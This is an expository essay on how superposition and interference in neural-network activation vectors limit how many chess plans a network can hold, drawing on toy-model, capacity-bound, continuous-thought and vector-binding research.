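# How superposition limits the number of plans a neural network can hold at once

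## Plans, activation vectors and superposition

A neural network that plays a game can plan without a separate search program. Between reading a position and giving a move, it can compute with moves several turns ahead, entirely in the numbers that pass from one of its layers to the next. The network has a limited set of these numbers. It can pack more into them than one would expect, which researchers call superposition, but the things it packs together interfere with one another. This interference may affect planning, because a network that compares several plans has to keep them all in the same limited space.

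The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network, which proposes moves, with a search program that checks them. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which has to choose a move in one forward pass, a single run of the calculation from input to output. In one of their puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and a rook then gives mate on h4. Suppose that a queen check and a quiet rook move also look promising, each with its own continuation. A search program would store all three lines in computer memory and work through them one by one. The network has no such memory, so its activations have to hold whatever it computes about the three moves until the pass ends.

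Leela's network holds a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025). Each list is called an activation vector, and its length is called its width, d. The network updates the 64 vectors in 15 stages, called layers, and information can pass between squares within each layer. A layer's activations are all the vectors after that layer, which here contain 64 × 768 = 49,152 numbers. A language model has the same arrangement, but with one vector for each token (a word or a piece of a word) instead of each square.

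The individual numbers in a vector often have no clear meaning. The usual working assumption is that a network represents a property of its input as a direction in the vector space, and a property represented this way is called a feature. For example, "the knight can reach g6" might be a feature in a chess network. When several features are active, meaning present for the current input, the vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) reviews much evidence for this assumption but also reports exceptions, such as days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle.

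A candidate line is larger than a feature because it is a complete plan, consisting of an ordered sequence of moves such as knight to g6, pawn takes, rook to h4. A network that holds only a high score for "knight to g6" has not stored a line, because the score doesn't include the moves that follow.

### Three directions in a plane

A vector of width d has room for at most d directions that are all perpendicular to each other. Superposition means storing more features than that, by giving them directions that are nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular. The smallest useful picture has three features in a vector of two numbers, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through it. Draw three arrows of length 1 from the centre of a circle, 120 degrees apart. The overlap of two arrows is their dot product, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if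 they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Here it is −1/2 for every pair. (That is a long way from perpendicular. Wide vectors allow much smaller overlaps.)

To read a feature, a network can take the dot product of the whole vector with that feature's arrow. This gives:

reading of feature i = strength of i + the sum, over all other active features j, of (overlap of i and j) × (strength of j)

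Everything after the plus sign is interference. The network can then pass the readings through a ReLU, a standard function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. A few cases show how well this works:

| Strengths of the three features | Readings | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
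| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, it is recovered exactly, so three features fit in two dimensions. When two equally strong features are active, each is recovered at half strength. If one is much weaker than the other, the weaker one disappears, which would be a problem if it were part of a useful plan. Three equally strong features cancel completely.

The disappearance and the cancellation are different kinds of failure. When the strengths are 1 and 0.4, the vector still contains both features, and a readout designed for at most two active features would recover them exactly. When all three features are equally strong, the vector is the same as if none were active, and Shi and colleagues point out that no readout can tell these cases apart. So the number of features that fit depends on both the width and the readout, and the limits differ a great deal between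 readouts.

### The 2022 toy model

Researchers had already speculated about superposition in neural networks, and compressed sensing had long provided mathematical methods for recovering a mostly-zero signal from a small number of measurements. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) then showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn superposition in ordinary training.

The network in "Toy Models of Superposition" received lists of n made-up features. Each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compressed each list x into a shorter list of m numbers, h = Wx, and rebuilt the original from it, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b is a set of adjustable offsets that can push small false readings below zero, where ReLU sets them to zero. Training reduced the squared error of the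 rebuilt list, with more weight on features marked as important.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how rare they were. When all five were always present, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs with opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. A version without the final ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however rare the features were.

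Rarity helps because features interfere only when they are active together. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, two given features are active together with probability p². Shi and colleagues give an example with two on-or-off features stored in a single number, one as +1 and the other as −1. Errors occur only when both are on, because they cancel and the ReLU readout returns "neither". The expected squared error is therefore 2p². Reserving the number for one feature and ignoring the other gives an expected squared error of p. Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below 1/2, and at p = 0.05 its error is a tenth as large (0.005 against 0.05).

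The rarity of features only partly helps with planning. A feature that belongs to a rival plan may be rare over the whole of training, but it will tend to be active together with the features of other plans in the positions where there are plans to compare. Being rare on average doesn't prevent interference when many features are active in the same position.

Training can lessen the problem. Elhage and colleagues found that features which regularly occur together tend to get perpendicular directions where there is room for them. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) found arrangements in which the interference between such features is constructive and makes them easier to read. It is not known whether the features of competing chess lines occur together regularly enough for either effect. Elhage and colleagues also thought it very unclear how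 much of their toy model would carry over to real networks.

### Two meanings of one word

Research on reasoning in language models uses "superposition" for something else. A language model normally reasons by writing words. In some newer systems it feeds an activation vector back to itself as a reasoning step in place of a written word, and this vector is a continuous thought. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, designed a two-layer transformer (the type of network behind language models, and also behind Leela) that uses such thoughts to solve a search problem: in a graph of nodes and one-way links, which of two candidate nodes can one reach from a given start? In their construction the thought after c steps is

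(1/√N) × the sum of the vectors of all N nodes that one can reach within c steps

At each step, the network attends to the links that start at nodes already in the sum and adds the nodes where those links end. A filter then removes weak stray signals and evens out the weights. In this way the network runs a breadth-first search inside a single vector, exploring every branch at the same pace.

A path mixture is a weighted sum of the states on several search paths. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) uses a more general definition, under which a model reasons in superposition if its activation vector encodes a distribution over several candidate continuations.

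A path mixture doesn't have to involve shared dimensions. Zhu and colleagues assume that the vectors of any two nodes are exactly perpendicular, so the width must be at least the number of nodes. If the search has reached three nodes, each of them has a reading of 1/√3, about 0.58, and every other node has a reading of exactly 0. There is no interference, unlike with the three arrows in the plane, which cancelled to nothing. Gu and Fu (2026), in *Emergence of Frontier Superposition*, call the two kinds of superposition "mathematically distinct despite the shared name".

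When there are more possible states than dimensions, the states' vectors can't all be perpendicular, so a mixture of them will suffer from interference. This is true of chess, which has far more possible positions than a 768-dimensional space has perpendicular directions. A successful path mixture is therefore evidence about the width limit only if the possible states outnumber the dimensions.

The mixture also stores only the frontier, the set of states that the search has reached so far. This is less than a set of plans because it leaves out the path that led to each state. The frontier is enough to determine whether a node is reachable, but not which steps lead to it.

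### The hypothesis

The claim that superposition limits parallel planning is a chain with three links:

1. Each candidate line that a network holds uses up active features.
2. Interference grows with the number of active features, until the network can no longer read the lines reliably.
3. Training therefore favours networks that follow few lines over networks that expand many.

Any of these assumptions could be wrong. Two lines may share most of their features, or a network may store them in the vectors of different squares, where they don't interfere. On the other hand, the network must also record which move comes at which step of which line, which is called binding, and this may take additional features. How interference grows with the number of active features depends on how much they overlap and how they are read out. Perpendicular features don't interfere, however many are active.

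The step from interference to training is the most speculative part of the argument. A network may follow one plan because one is usually enough. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute the collapse of mixtures in pretrained language models to the models' tendency to commit to a single next word, which has no obvious connection with width. *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence in the other direction, with a mathematical analysis showing that training can lead a model to give comparable weight to several search paths while the right one is uncertain.

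Three plausible moves at each of three steps give 27 candidate lines. A broad strategy expands all 27. A beam-like strategy keeps a short list of the best, perhaps three, and discards the rest as it goes. A single-line strategy follows one. If the hypothesis is right, narrower vectors and longer lines should, other things being equal, push trained networks from broad strategies towards a short list or a single line.

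No study appears to have directly measured how superposition limits the number of plans a trained game-playing network can hold at once. The available evidence consists of theorems about vectors, toy experiments with small networks, and studies of game-playing networks designed to answer other questions. Jenner and colleagues, for instance, traced only the best line in each puzzle, so their results leave open whether Leela also held others. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later reported signs that it does.

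### Tools for looking inside

Most of the evidence about trained networks comes from four tools. One is the linear probe, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as the landing square of a future move, from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, though the network may not use it. The information may still be present if the probe fails. In the example of two features in one number, the best linear readout accounts for only half the variation in each feature, even when a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly.

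The logit lens applies a network's final output stage to the activations of an earlier layer, which shows what the network would output if the later layers added nothing. Sandmann and colleagues adapted it to Leela to rank the legal moves after every layer. The ranking covers only the network's next move, so it cannot distinguish two lines that begin with the same move.

In activation patching, researchers run a network on two inputs that differ in a small detail, such as a chess position with and without a certain pawn. They copy an activation from one run into the other and measure how the output changes. A large change means the output depended on information in that activation. Patching can miss effects that are spread over many components. Cruz found that probes could detect the opponent's replies in Leela, but patching gave no conclusive sign that the network used them.

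Ablation removes a component, usually by setting its output to zero or to an average value. The component can be as small as a single connection between two squares. If performance collapses, the component probably mattered. But Bereska and Gavves warn that such interventions can also push a network into a state it never enters in normal use, and then the collapse is little evidence of what the component does.

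## How many features can be active in one vector

Two numbers describe how much an activation vector can hold. The first, n, is the number of features that have a direction in the vector, whether or not the current input activates them. The second, k, is the number of features active at the same time. A chess network might have directions for tens of thousands of patterns, with only a handful active in any one position. n can grow exponentially with the vector's width d, but k cannot. Planning depends mainly on k, because a network can compare rival plans only when they are active together.

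### Why so many directions fit

Suppose a network's directions are random. Each direction is a list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1, so the average square is 1/d. The overlap of two random directions has the same distribution as one of these numbers, because if we rotate the axes so that one direction lies along an axis, the overlap is the other direction's coordinate on that axis. The overlap therefore has a mean of 0, a variance of 1/d and a standard deviation of 1/√d. At Leela's width of 768, the typical size of an overlap is about 0.036.

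Large overlaps between random directions are very rare. The probability that two of them overlap by more than ε, in either sign, is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). There are about n²/2 pairs among n directions, so every pair can stay below ε as long as n is below about e^(dε²/4). Doubling the width d squares this limit. For ε = 0.2, the limit is about 2,200 directions at width 768 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ at width 4,096.

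Small overlaps between pairs of features don't guarantee that a network can read a sum of many features. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved that the number of features, n, can be exponential in the vector's width even when a single fixed linear readout has to recover every feature's strength, but their result holds the number of active features, k, fixed. Shi and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the width needed for such a readout grows only with the logarithm of n, but nearly with the square of k.

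### The noise from k active features

When k features are active at strength 1, we can read all n features by taking dot products. Without interference, an active feature would give 1 and an inactive one 0. Each overlap contributing to the interference has a variance of 1/d, and the variances of independent errors add, so the interference has a variance of about k/d and a standard deviation of about √(k/d). The standard deviation grows with the square root of k because the overlaps have random signs and partly cancel.

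Suppose the network treats a feature as active when its reading is above 1/2. A reading then comes out wrong only if the interference exceeds 1/2 in the harmful direction, which is ½√(d/k) standard deviations. For normally distributed noise, the probability of this is roughly e^(−d/(8k)), leaving out a factor that matters less. With n readings, the expected number of errors is about n × e^(−d/(8k)), and this is below 1 when

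k < d / (8 ln n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Here are three examples (the values of n are only illustrations, since nobody knows how many features such networks represent):

| Width d | Features n | Limit on active features k |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,000 | about 1 |
| 768 | 10,000 | about 10 |
| 4,096 | 100,000 | about 44 |

The limit on active features is proportional to the vector's width but depends only weakly on n, the total number of features. At width 768, increasing n from 10,000 to a million lowers the limit from about 10 to about 7.

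Beyond the limit, the number of wrong readings rises quickly. With 10,000 features at width 768, ten active features cause about 0.06 wrong readings per vector on average, so most vectors have none. Twenty active features cause about ten wrong readings, and forty cause about 140. Nearly all of those 140 are inactive features that look active, and they outnumber the active ones by more than three to one.

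*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) confirms this estimate by proving that d = 8k ln(n − k) is a sharp threshold for random directions and a random set of active features. As k and n/k grow, the probability that all n readings are correct approaches 1 if the width d is larger than this threshold by any fixed percentage, and approaches 0 if it is smaller by any fixed percentage.

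Inactive features far outnumber active ones, so the largest false reading is usually further from 0 than the weakest true reading is from 1. A cut-off above 1/2 therefore works better. By the same theorem, the best cut-off reduces the necessary width to 2k(√ln k + √ln(n − k))². At width 768 with 10,000 features, the best cut-off is about 0.64, and it raises the limit from about 10 active features to about 17.

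A more elaborate readout, such as the standard method called the Lasso, can do better still. The Lasso looks for a small set of features that together reproduce the vector, instead of judging each feature separately. Li and colleagues cite a result that it needs a width of about 2k ln(n − k), which would allow about 40 active features in the same example. But the Lasso solves an optimisation problem, usually in many steps, while a layer of a neural network computes weighted sums and applies a simple function to them. A network could perhaps approximate the Lasso over several layers, but that would leave fewer layers for planning.

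All these figures are for yes-or-no readings. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) explains that when n is much larger than d, no linear readout can make all its errors much smaller than 1/√d, but a readout with a cut-off only needs the total interference to stay below the margin. With ten active features at width 768, a typical error is 0.11, which is small enough to tell whether a feature is present, but not to tell a strength of 0.75 from one of 0.70. A network that stores the scores of two promising moves as strengths might need to tell such close values apart.

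### Unlucky sets of features

So far, the active features have been chosen at random. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, August 2026) compares random sets of active features with the worst possible sets. Each feature is either on or off, and the readout is the one from the 2022 toy model, which uses dot products, offsets and a ReLU. The readout succeeds if the active features, and no others, come out positive.

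One example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues has 50 features in a vector of 25 numbers, arranged so that every overlap is either +1/7 or −1/7. If three features are active, an inactive feature's reading is at most 3/7 and an active feature's reading is at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7, so a cut-off between these values always works. If four are active, some sets raise an inactive feature's reading to 4/7, while others lower the same feature's reading to 1 − 3/7 = 4/7 when it is active. No cut-off can separate these two cases, so the readout can't handle every set of four. It can still handle some larger sets, and they show a set of six that it recovers without error because the positive and negative overlaps happen to balance.

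Their theorems extend this contrast to larger vectors:

| Active features | Directions | Number the readout can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Random set | evenly distributed, small overlaps | up to order d/log n, with high probability |
| Any set | random (normally distributed) | at least order √(d/log n), at most order √d |
| Any set | as evenly spread as possible | exactly known, about √d/2 when n is much larger than d |

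The result for random sets gives only a sufficient condition, so it doesn't show that larger sets fail. But for random directions, the sharp threshold found by Li and colleagues shows that this readout can handle at most on the order of d/log n active features.

Worst-case limits are lower because the overlaps with one feature can all have the same sign, which makes the interference grow in proportion to k instead of √k. These limits are especially low for random directions because some pairs overlap much more than is typical. With 10,000 features at width 768, the largest overlaps with a given direction are about 0.13, nearly four times the typical size. Four active features with overlaps this large can push an inactive feature's reading to about 1/2. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers only one active feature at these sizes, though the true limit is probably a little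 higher.

When the directions are spread as evenly as possible, the formula gives about 14 active features at width 768 and about 32 at width 4,096. The worst-case figure of 14 is higher than the simple estimate of 10 for random sets because that estimate assumed random directions. A perfectly even spread removes the few large overlaps that cause most of the interference, but it is possible only for certain combinations of n and d. At Leela's width, how a network arranges its directions could matter as much as which features are active.

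### Are rival plans a random set?

The features of rival plans are probably related, rather than a random selection. In the puzzle with the knight move to g6, the three promising lines may involve the same king, the same open file and some of the same defenders. Features for related things may well have related directions. For example, some features that tend to occur together formed clusters in the toy models of Prieto and colleagues.

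Features that are even slightly related can interfere a lot. Suppose ten features are active and a related but inactive feature overlaps with each of them by +0.05, which is not much more than the typical random overlap of 0.036. The ten contributions add up to 0.5, which is at the cut-off. If the signs of the overlaps were random, the typical interference would be only about 0.16.

Interference is most harmful for features that are nearly true of the chess position. When two active features overlap positively, each strengthens the other's reading, which helps if the network only needs to detect that both are present. False readings appear among inactive features related to the active ones, such as "the rook can reach h4" when another piece blocks the way. Whether a plan works often depends on this kind of detail.

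However, to produce a truly worst-case set, someone would have to choose the active features knowing their directions, and ordinary chess positions don't arise that way. Training may also give perpendicular directions to features that often occur together, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. A network could also learn an offset that cancels a shift in the readings, if the shift is about the same in every position where it occurs. Neither remedy would help much with unusual combinations of features, which difficult positions may well contain.

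Rival plans therefore probably fall between the random case and the worst case. For a vector of width 768 with 10,000 features and a simple cut-off, that would allow roughly 4 to 17 active features. This is an inference from theorems about idealised vectors, and no study seems to have tested it in a game-playing network. The limit would also have to cover everything else the vector records, such as which piece stands on the square. One plan takes up several features, and marking the order of its moves would take more.

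### A limit for any readout

The estimates above depend on how the network reads the vector. Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning*, derived a bound that applies to every readout. They studied language models that reason with continuous thoughts, where each thought is a weighted average of the vectors for B of v possible states. Here v corresponds to n, and B to k.

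The argument is about volume:

1. Each state's vector has a length of at most 1, so an average of such vectors also has a length of at most 1.
2. A later part of the network must identify the set of B states from the average, even if an error of length up to δ has shifted it. This δ is the noise margin.
3. Draw a ball of radius δ around the average for each possible set. No two balls can overlap, since a point in both would have to stand for two different sets.
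4. All the balls lie inside a larger ball of radius 1 + δ. In d dimensions, the larger ball has ((1 + δ)/δ)^d times the volume of a small one, so there can be at most that many sets.
5. The number of ways to choose B states out of v is at least (v/B)^B. Taking logarithms gives the bound:

B log(v/B) ≤ d log((1 + δ)/δ)

If the margin stays fixed, the required width grows at least in proportion to B log(v/B). Gozeten and colleagues also ran experiments on the trade-off between width and the number of paths, which are covered in a later section.

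A larger noise margin δ lets the readout tolerate larger errors, but fewer sets fit. Reducing δ makes room for more sets only slowly, because δ appears inside a logarithm. Going from 0.1 to 0.01 roughly doubles the right-hand side. As δ approaches 0, the right-hand side grows without limit and the bound disappears.

The bound is misleading at width 768 with 10,000 possible states and δ = 0.1. It allows B to be as large as about 690, far more than the estimates for simple readouts, but a margin of 0.1 is impossible for mixtures of that size. In an equal mixture of B states, each state has a weight of 1/B, so replacing one state with another moves the average by at most 2/B. The balls can therefore be separate only if δ is smaller than 1/B, and a margin of 0.1 requires fewer than ten states, whatever the width. A network could avoid this limit by adding the states at full strength instead of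 averaging them, but the vector would then be longer and the volume argument would need a larger outer ball.

The packing bound is a weak limit on information, and simple readouts fail long before a vector reaches its information capacity. Specifying which 10 of 10,000 features are active takes about 111 bits, whereas a vector of 768 numbers at 16 bits each contains 12,288 bits.

### Can exact numbers avoid the limit?

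Perhaps a better code could use the vector's unused room. With exact real numbers, a single number can store any set of features. Feature 1 can have the value 1/2, feature 2 the value 1/4, feature 3 the value 1/8 and so on. If we add up the values of the active features, the binary digits of the sum show which features are active. As Shi and colleagues point out, a finite width limits the number of distinguishable messages only if precision is also limited.

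*MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten et al., 2026) uses a related idea to train language models to represent a short sequence of written tokens in each continuous thought. The training target has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, equal to the total weight of the positions where that token occurs. If all positions have equal weight, "7 7 3" and "7 3 7" have the same target, because both contain two 7s and one 3. With weights in the proportion 1, 0.9 and 0.81, the total for "7" is 1.9 in the first sequence and 1.81 in the second, so the targets differ.

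Suleymanzade and colleagues proved that the target determines the sequence (the encoding is injective) if and only if no two sets of positions have the same total weight. Weights that shrink by a constant rational factor between 0 and 1, such as 0.9, meet this condition for sequences of any finite length. If two sets had equal totals, the factor would have to solve a polynomial equation whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1, and the only nonzero rational numbers that can do so are 1 and −1.

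But recovery that is exact in principle can require extreme precision. Suleymanzade and colleagues show that recovery is certain as long as the error in every entry is less than half the smallest gap between two totals. With a factor of 0.9, this gap is about 0.000004 for 11 tokens and about 0.0000012 for 12. With the 32 bits computers usually use to store such numbers, recovery is guaranteed for up to 11 tokens. The guarantee is cautious, so 12 might also work. With 16-bit half-precision numbers, recovery is guaranteed for only up to four tokens.

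The theorem also concerns the training target, which has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. It doesn't show that a model can pack that target into a much narrower activation vector. In one test, Suleymanzade and colleagues projected the thoughts of a trained model with about a billion parameters back onto its vocabulary. The five highest-ranked tokens included 68.6% of the tokens in the original sequences. Some of the shortfall may come from sequences with more than five different tokens, but the result still falls well short of demonstrating perfect storage. A version trained with lossless weights solved 57.2% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 54.2% for a version trained with equal weights.

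*MUX* also proves that a continuous thought can carry out an exact breadth-first search. The construction gives each node two coordinates of its own, one for whether the node is on the current frontier and one for whether the search has already reached it, so a graph with 10,000 nodes would need a width of 20,000. It avoids interference by having enough dimensions to keep the nodes separate, as does the construction by Zhu and colleagues, which gives the nodes perpendicular vectors.

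There is a code that really does use few dimensions. Li and colleagues mention one that stores k features in 2k numbers, regardless of n. Number the features and suppose that features 3 and 5 are active. The polynomial

(y − 3)²(y − 5)² = y⁴ − 16y³ + 94y² − 240y + 225

is zero at 3 and 5 and at least 1 at every other whole number. A network would only have to store the four coefficients −16, 94, −240 and 225. To check feature 4, it would calculate the polynomial at y = 4, which gives 1, so feature 4 is inactive. This readout is just a weighted sum of the stored numbers with a cut-off, which a neural network can easily compute. The code itself is different from superposition, because the four numbers are not a sum of one direction for each active feature.

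The code again requires high precision. For ten active features out of 10,000, it needs only 20 numbers, but one of them can be almost as large as 10^80. The readout still has to distinguish 0 from 1. A standard 64-bit number keeps only about 16 significant digits, so rounding errors would be much larger than that difference.

The binary code also needs a complicated readout. As the stored number goes from 0 to 1, its twentieth binary digit switches between 0 and 1 about a million times. A single layer would need roughly a million ReLU units to follow these changes. A deeper network could extract the digits one at a time with far fewer units, but it would use more layers, and any error in the stored number larger than about one part in a million could change the result.

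In a trained network, the same vector normally carries other features, and their interference adds noise to any simple readout, on top of the rounding error. With ten active features in random directions at width 768, the typical interference is 0.11, almost 30,000 times the gap between the closest 11-token sequences in *MUX*.

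## What it costs to store a whole plan

Suppose a network stores two plans, "A then B" and "C then D", by adding the directions of the four moves. The resulting vector is a + b + c + d. But "A then D" and "C then B" give the same sum, so the vector doesn't show which pair of plans it came from. If A wins only when B follows, the vector leaves out the reason for playing A.

A wider vector doesn't help, because the two sums would be identical even if the four directions were perpendicular and didn't interfere with each other.

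Researchers call this the binding problem. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, trace it to Frank Rosenblatt, who described a simple form of it in neural networks in 1961, and to later debates in neuroscience started by Peter Milner and Christoph von der Malsburg. In their example, a network with separate features for colours and fruits is shown a red apple and a green pear, but the same four features would be active for a green apple and a red pear. *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* (2015) makes the same point with a square above a triangle, and adds that most pattern recognition benchmarks avoid the problem by design. Another name for the problem is the "superposition catastrophe", where "superposition" only means adding vectors together, whether or not they share dimensions.

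Marking each move with its step solves only part of the problem. If the vector records that A and C are first moves and B and D are second moves, "A then D" still fits. If L lines of T steps have no moves in common, the same vector fits (L!)^(T−1) different sets of lines. That is 36 sets for three lines of three moves, and about 207 million for five lines of five. The rules of chess would exclude many of these, since a pawn can't capture on g6 unless there is something to capture. But a rook move to h4 may be legal in several lines and give mate in only one.

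How much capacity a network needs to tell plans apart depends on how it encodes them. Suppose it uses a single vector of width 768 to store five-step plans for a game with 30 options at every step. There are 30⁵ = 24.3 million possible plans. If they are all equally likely, specifying one takes log₂(24,300,000) ≈ 24.5 bits.

### Keeping only the frontier

The cheapest solution is to give up the paths, as in the search construction by Zhu and colleagues. Each node that the search has reached takes one active feature, however long the path to it was. The links of the graph stay in the prompt, where the network can look them up at every step. (Zhu and colleagues describe each continuous thought as a superposition of search traces, but only the nodes appear in their formula.)

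A network could rebuild a path after the search, because each thought stays in the sequence as a separate vector and the sequence records how the frontier grew. To find a path to a node that first appears in the third thought, the network could look for a node in the second thought that links to it, then for a node in the first thought that links to that one. This requires several vectors and the full list of links. With only the last thought and the links, the network would have to search again.

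A game player needs to keep at least the first move of the path, because that is the move it has to play. A frontier that contains a winning position is of little use without the first move that leads there. The network could label every end state with its first move, but this would multiply the number of possible features by up to 30.

The frontier code saves the most when many paths lead to the same state, as when a chess player can make the same two quiet moves in either order. If no two paths meet, each end state identifies one complete line, but there are 24.3 million end states.

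### One direction for every line

A whole-line code gives each of the 24.3 million lines its own direction. Storing a line activates a single feature, so moves from different lines can't get mixed up. The threshold rule k < d/(8 ln n) allows 768/(8 × 17.0) ≈ 5.6 active features, so the code can hold at most five complete lines at once.

The number of directions is a bigger problem than interference. To check every line, the network would need to compute 24.3 million dot products of 768 numbers each, which would require about 18.7 billion weights. A sixth step would multiply the number of weights by 30. Reading out the second move of a stored line would require another table.

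Training would also have to form each direction separately. A line that never occurred in training would have no direction, even if all its moves were familiar. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) raises the same objection to codes that give each object its own unit. Such a code needs new units for "abc", "abd" and "acd", although these strings share most of their letters.

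The code is practical for a small set of lines. If a chess network had directions for 500 standard combinations, such as common mating patterns, the threshold rule would allow about 15 of them to be active at once.

### Marking each move with its step and its line

A bound code builds the direction for each move by combining parts for the move itself, its step, and the line it belongs to. With labels for up to eight lines, there are 30 × 5 × 8 = 1,200 possible features, and each stored line activates five of them. A new line needs no new directions because it only combines existing parts.

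One of the oldest ways to bind vectors is the tensor product, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. It multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and keeps all the products. If a move is a vector of 30 numbers, a step is a vector of 5 and a line label is a vector of 8, binding all three gives 1,200 numbers. If the move vectors are perpendicular to one another, and so are the step vectors and the label vectors, all 1,200 features can be active together without interference. But the result is wider than the 768 numbers available.

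The size grows much faster if the parts are themselves full-width vectors. Binding two vectors of 768 numbers gives 589,824 numbers, and binding three gives about 453 million. Gayler calls tensor products "thoroughly impractical" for this reason in *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*. Vector symbolic architectures are a family of methods that save space by compressing the products back to the original width.

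Gayler's own version uses vectors of +1s and −1s and binds two of them by multiplying them number by number, written a∘b. Any such vector multiplied by itself gives all 1s, so multiplying by a a second time undoes the binding: a∘(a∘b) = b. Here is a small example with eight numbers per move, which stores the pairs A–B and C–D:

| Vector | Its eight numbers |
|---|---|
| a | 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1 |
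| b | 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| c | −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1 |
| d | 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1 |
| a∘b | 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1 |
| c∘d | −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Stored vector: a∘b + c∘d | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, −2, −2 |
| After unbinding with a | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −2, −2, 2 |

To find which move goes with A, we multiply the stored vector by a. The result is b + a∘c∘d, where b is the right answer and a∘c∘d is noise. Its dot product with each move's vector, divided by eight, is 0.75 for B and −0.25 for A, C and D, so B is the best match. The wrong pairing, A with D and C with B, would give a different stored vector, (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −2, 2, −2), but the plain sum a + b + c + d is the same for both pairings.

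Eight numbers are enough only because these vectors happen to interfere little with each other. With random vectors that short, the noise would often be larger than the signal. At width 768, the typical noise from one other pair is about 0.036.

The example doesn't record order, since a∘b and b∘a are equal. It also fails when the same item occurs twice. Gayler discusses this with the sentence "The little star's beside a big star". Adding the vector for "star" to itself only gives a star of double strength. Binding each star to its own property doesn't fully solve the problem either, because

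little∘star + red∘star = (little + red)∘star

and the right-hand side could equally be one star that is both little and red. Gayler's solution is to bind everything about the first star to one label and everything about the second to another.

Chess lines have the same problem whenever a move occurs in two of them, and line labels solve it in the same way:

stored vector = the sum, over all lines i and steps j, of (label of line i) ∘ (label of step j) ∘ (the move at that step)

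To read the third move of the second line, the network multiplies the vector by the labels for line 2 and step 3, compares the result with all 30 moves and takes the best match.

The labels could come from a fixed supply, or the network could compute them. Gayler suggests shuffling the numbers in a description and using the result as its label, so that different descriptions get different labels. For plans, this would remove the limit of eight lines, but a later layer would need to have or reconstruct a line's label before it could read that line.

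A network could also label a step without a separate label vector, by shuffling the numbers in the step's own vector once for the first step, twice for the second and so on. A shuffle is multiplication by a fixed matrix, which neural network layers already do, so this kind of binding should be easy to learn. Nobody seems to have looked for line labels in a game-playing network.

### How much a bound vector can hold

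In *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018) calculated how many bound items fit in a vector. Their network stores a sequence of symbols by shuffling its vector at each step and adding the vector of the next symbol, so the number of times a symbol has been shuffled shows its position. To read a symbol, the network undoes the shuffles and picks the best match from the alphabet.

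As with unbound features, M symbols in the vector cause noise of about √(M/d) in each reading. The correct symbol has a reading of 1 plus noise, and the other b − 1 symbols in the alphabet have readings of noise alone. The probability that the correct one comes out highest is

∫ φ(x) Φ(x + √(d/M))^(b−1) dx

where φ is the normal bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Frady and colleagues showed that this formula holds for several vector symbolic architectures with quite different kinds of vectors and binding. Their simulations matched it closely.

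Accuracy can be converted into bits by measuring how much information the retrieved symbols give about the stored ones. The capacity is a little over 0.5 bits per dimension for large alphabets and nearly 0.4 for an alphabet of 27 symbols. It is highest when the network stores so many symbols that it gets a fair number wrong, because the additional symbols add more information than the errors remove. If almost every symbol has to be right, the capacity for the 27-symbol alphabet falls to about 0.27 bits per dimension.

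Interference lowers capacity as soon as two items share a vector. A vector of +1s and −1s that represents a single item can carry up to 1 bit per dimension, if there are enough items to choose from. In a network of 100 neurons, Frady and colleagues found that capacity drops to around 0.5 bits per dimension with two items and to about 0.2 with many.

In *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017) tested whether a network trained to choose its own code for the task would do better than these random codes. It did no better, but the symbols in that task were also random, so a learned code had no structure to exploit.

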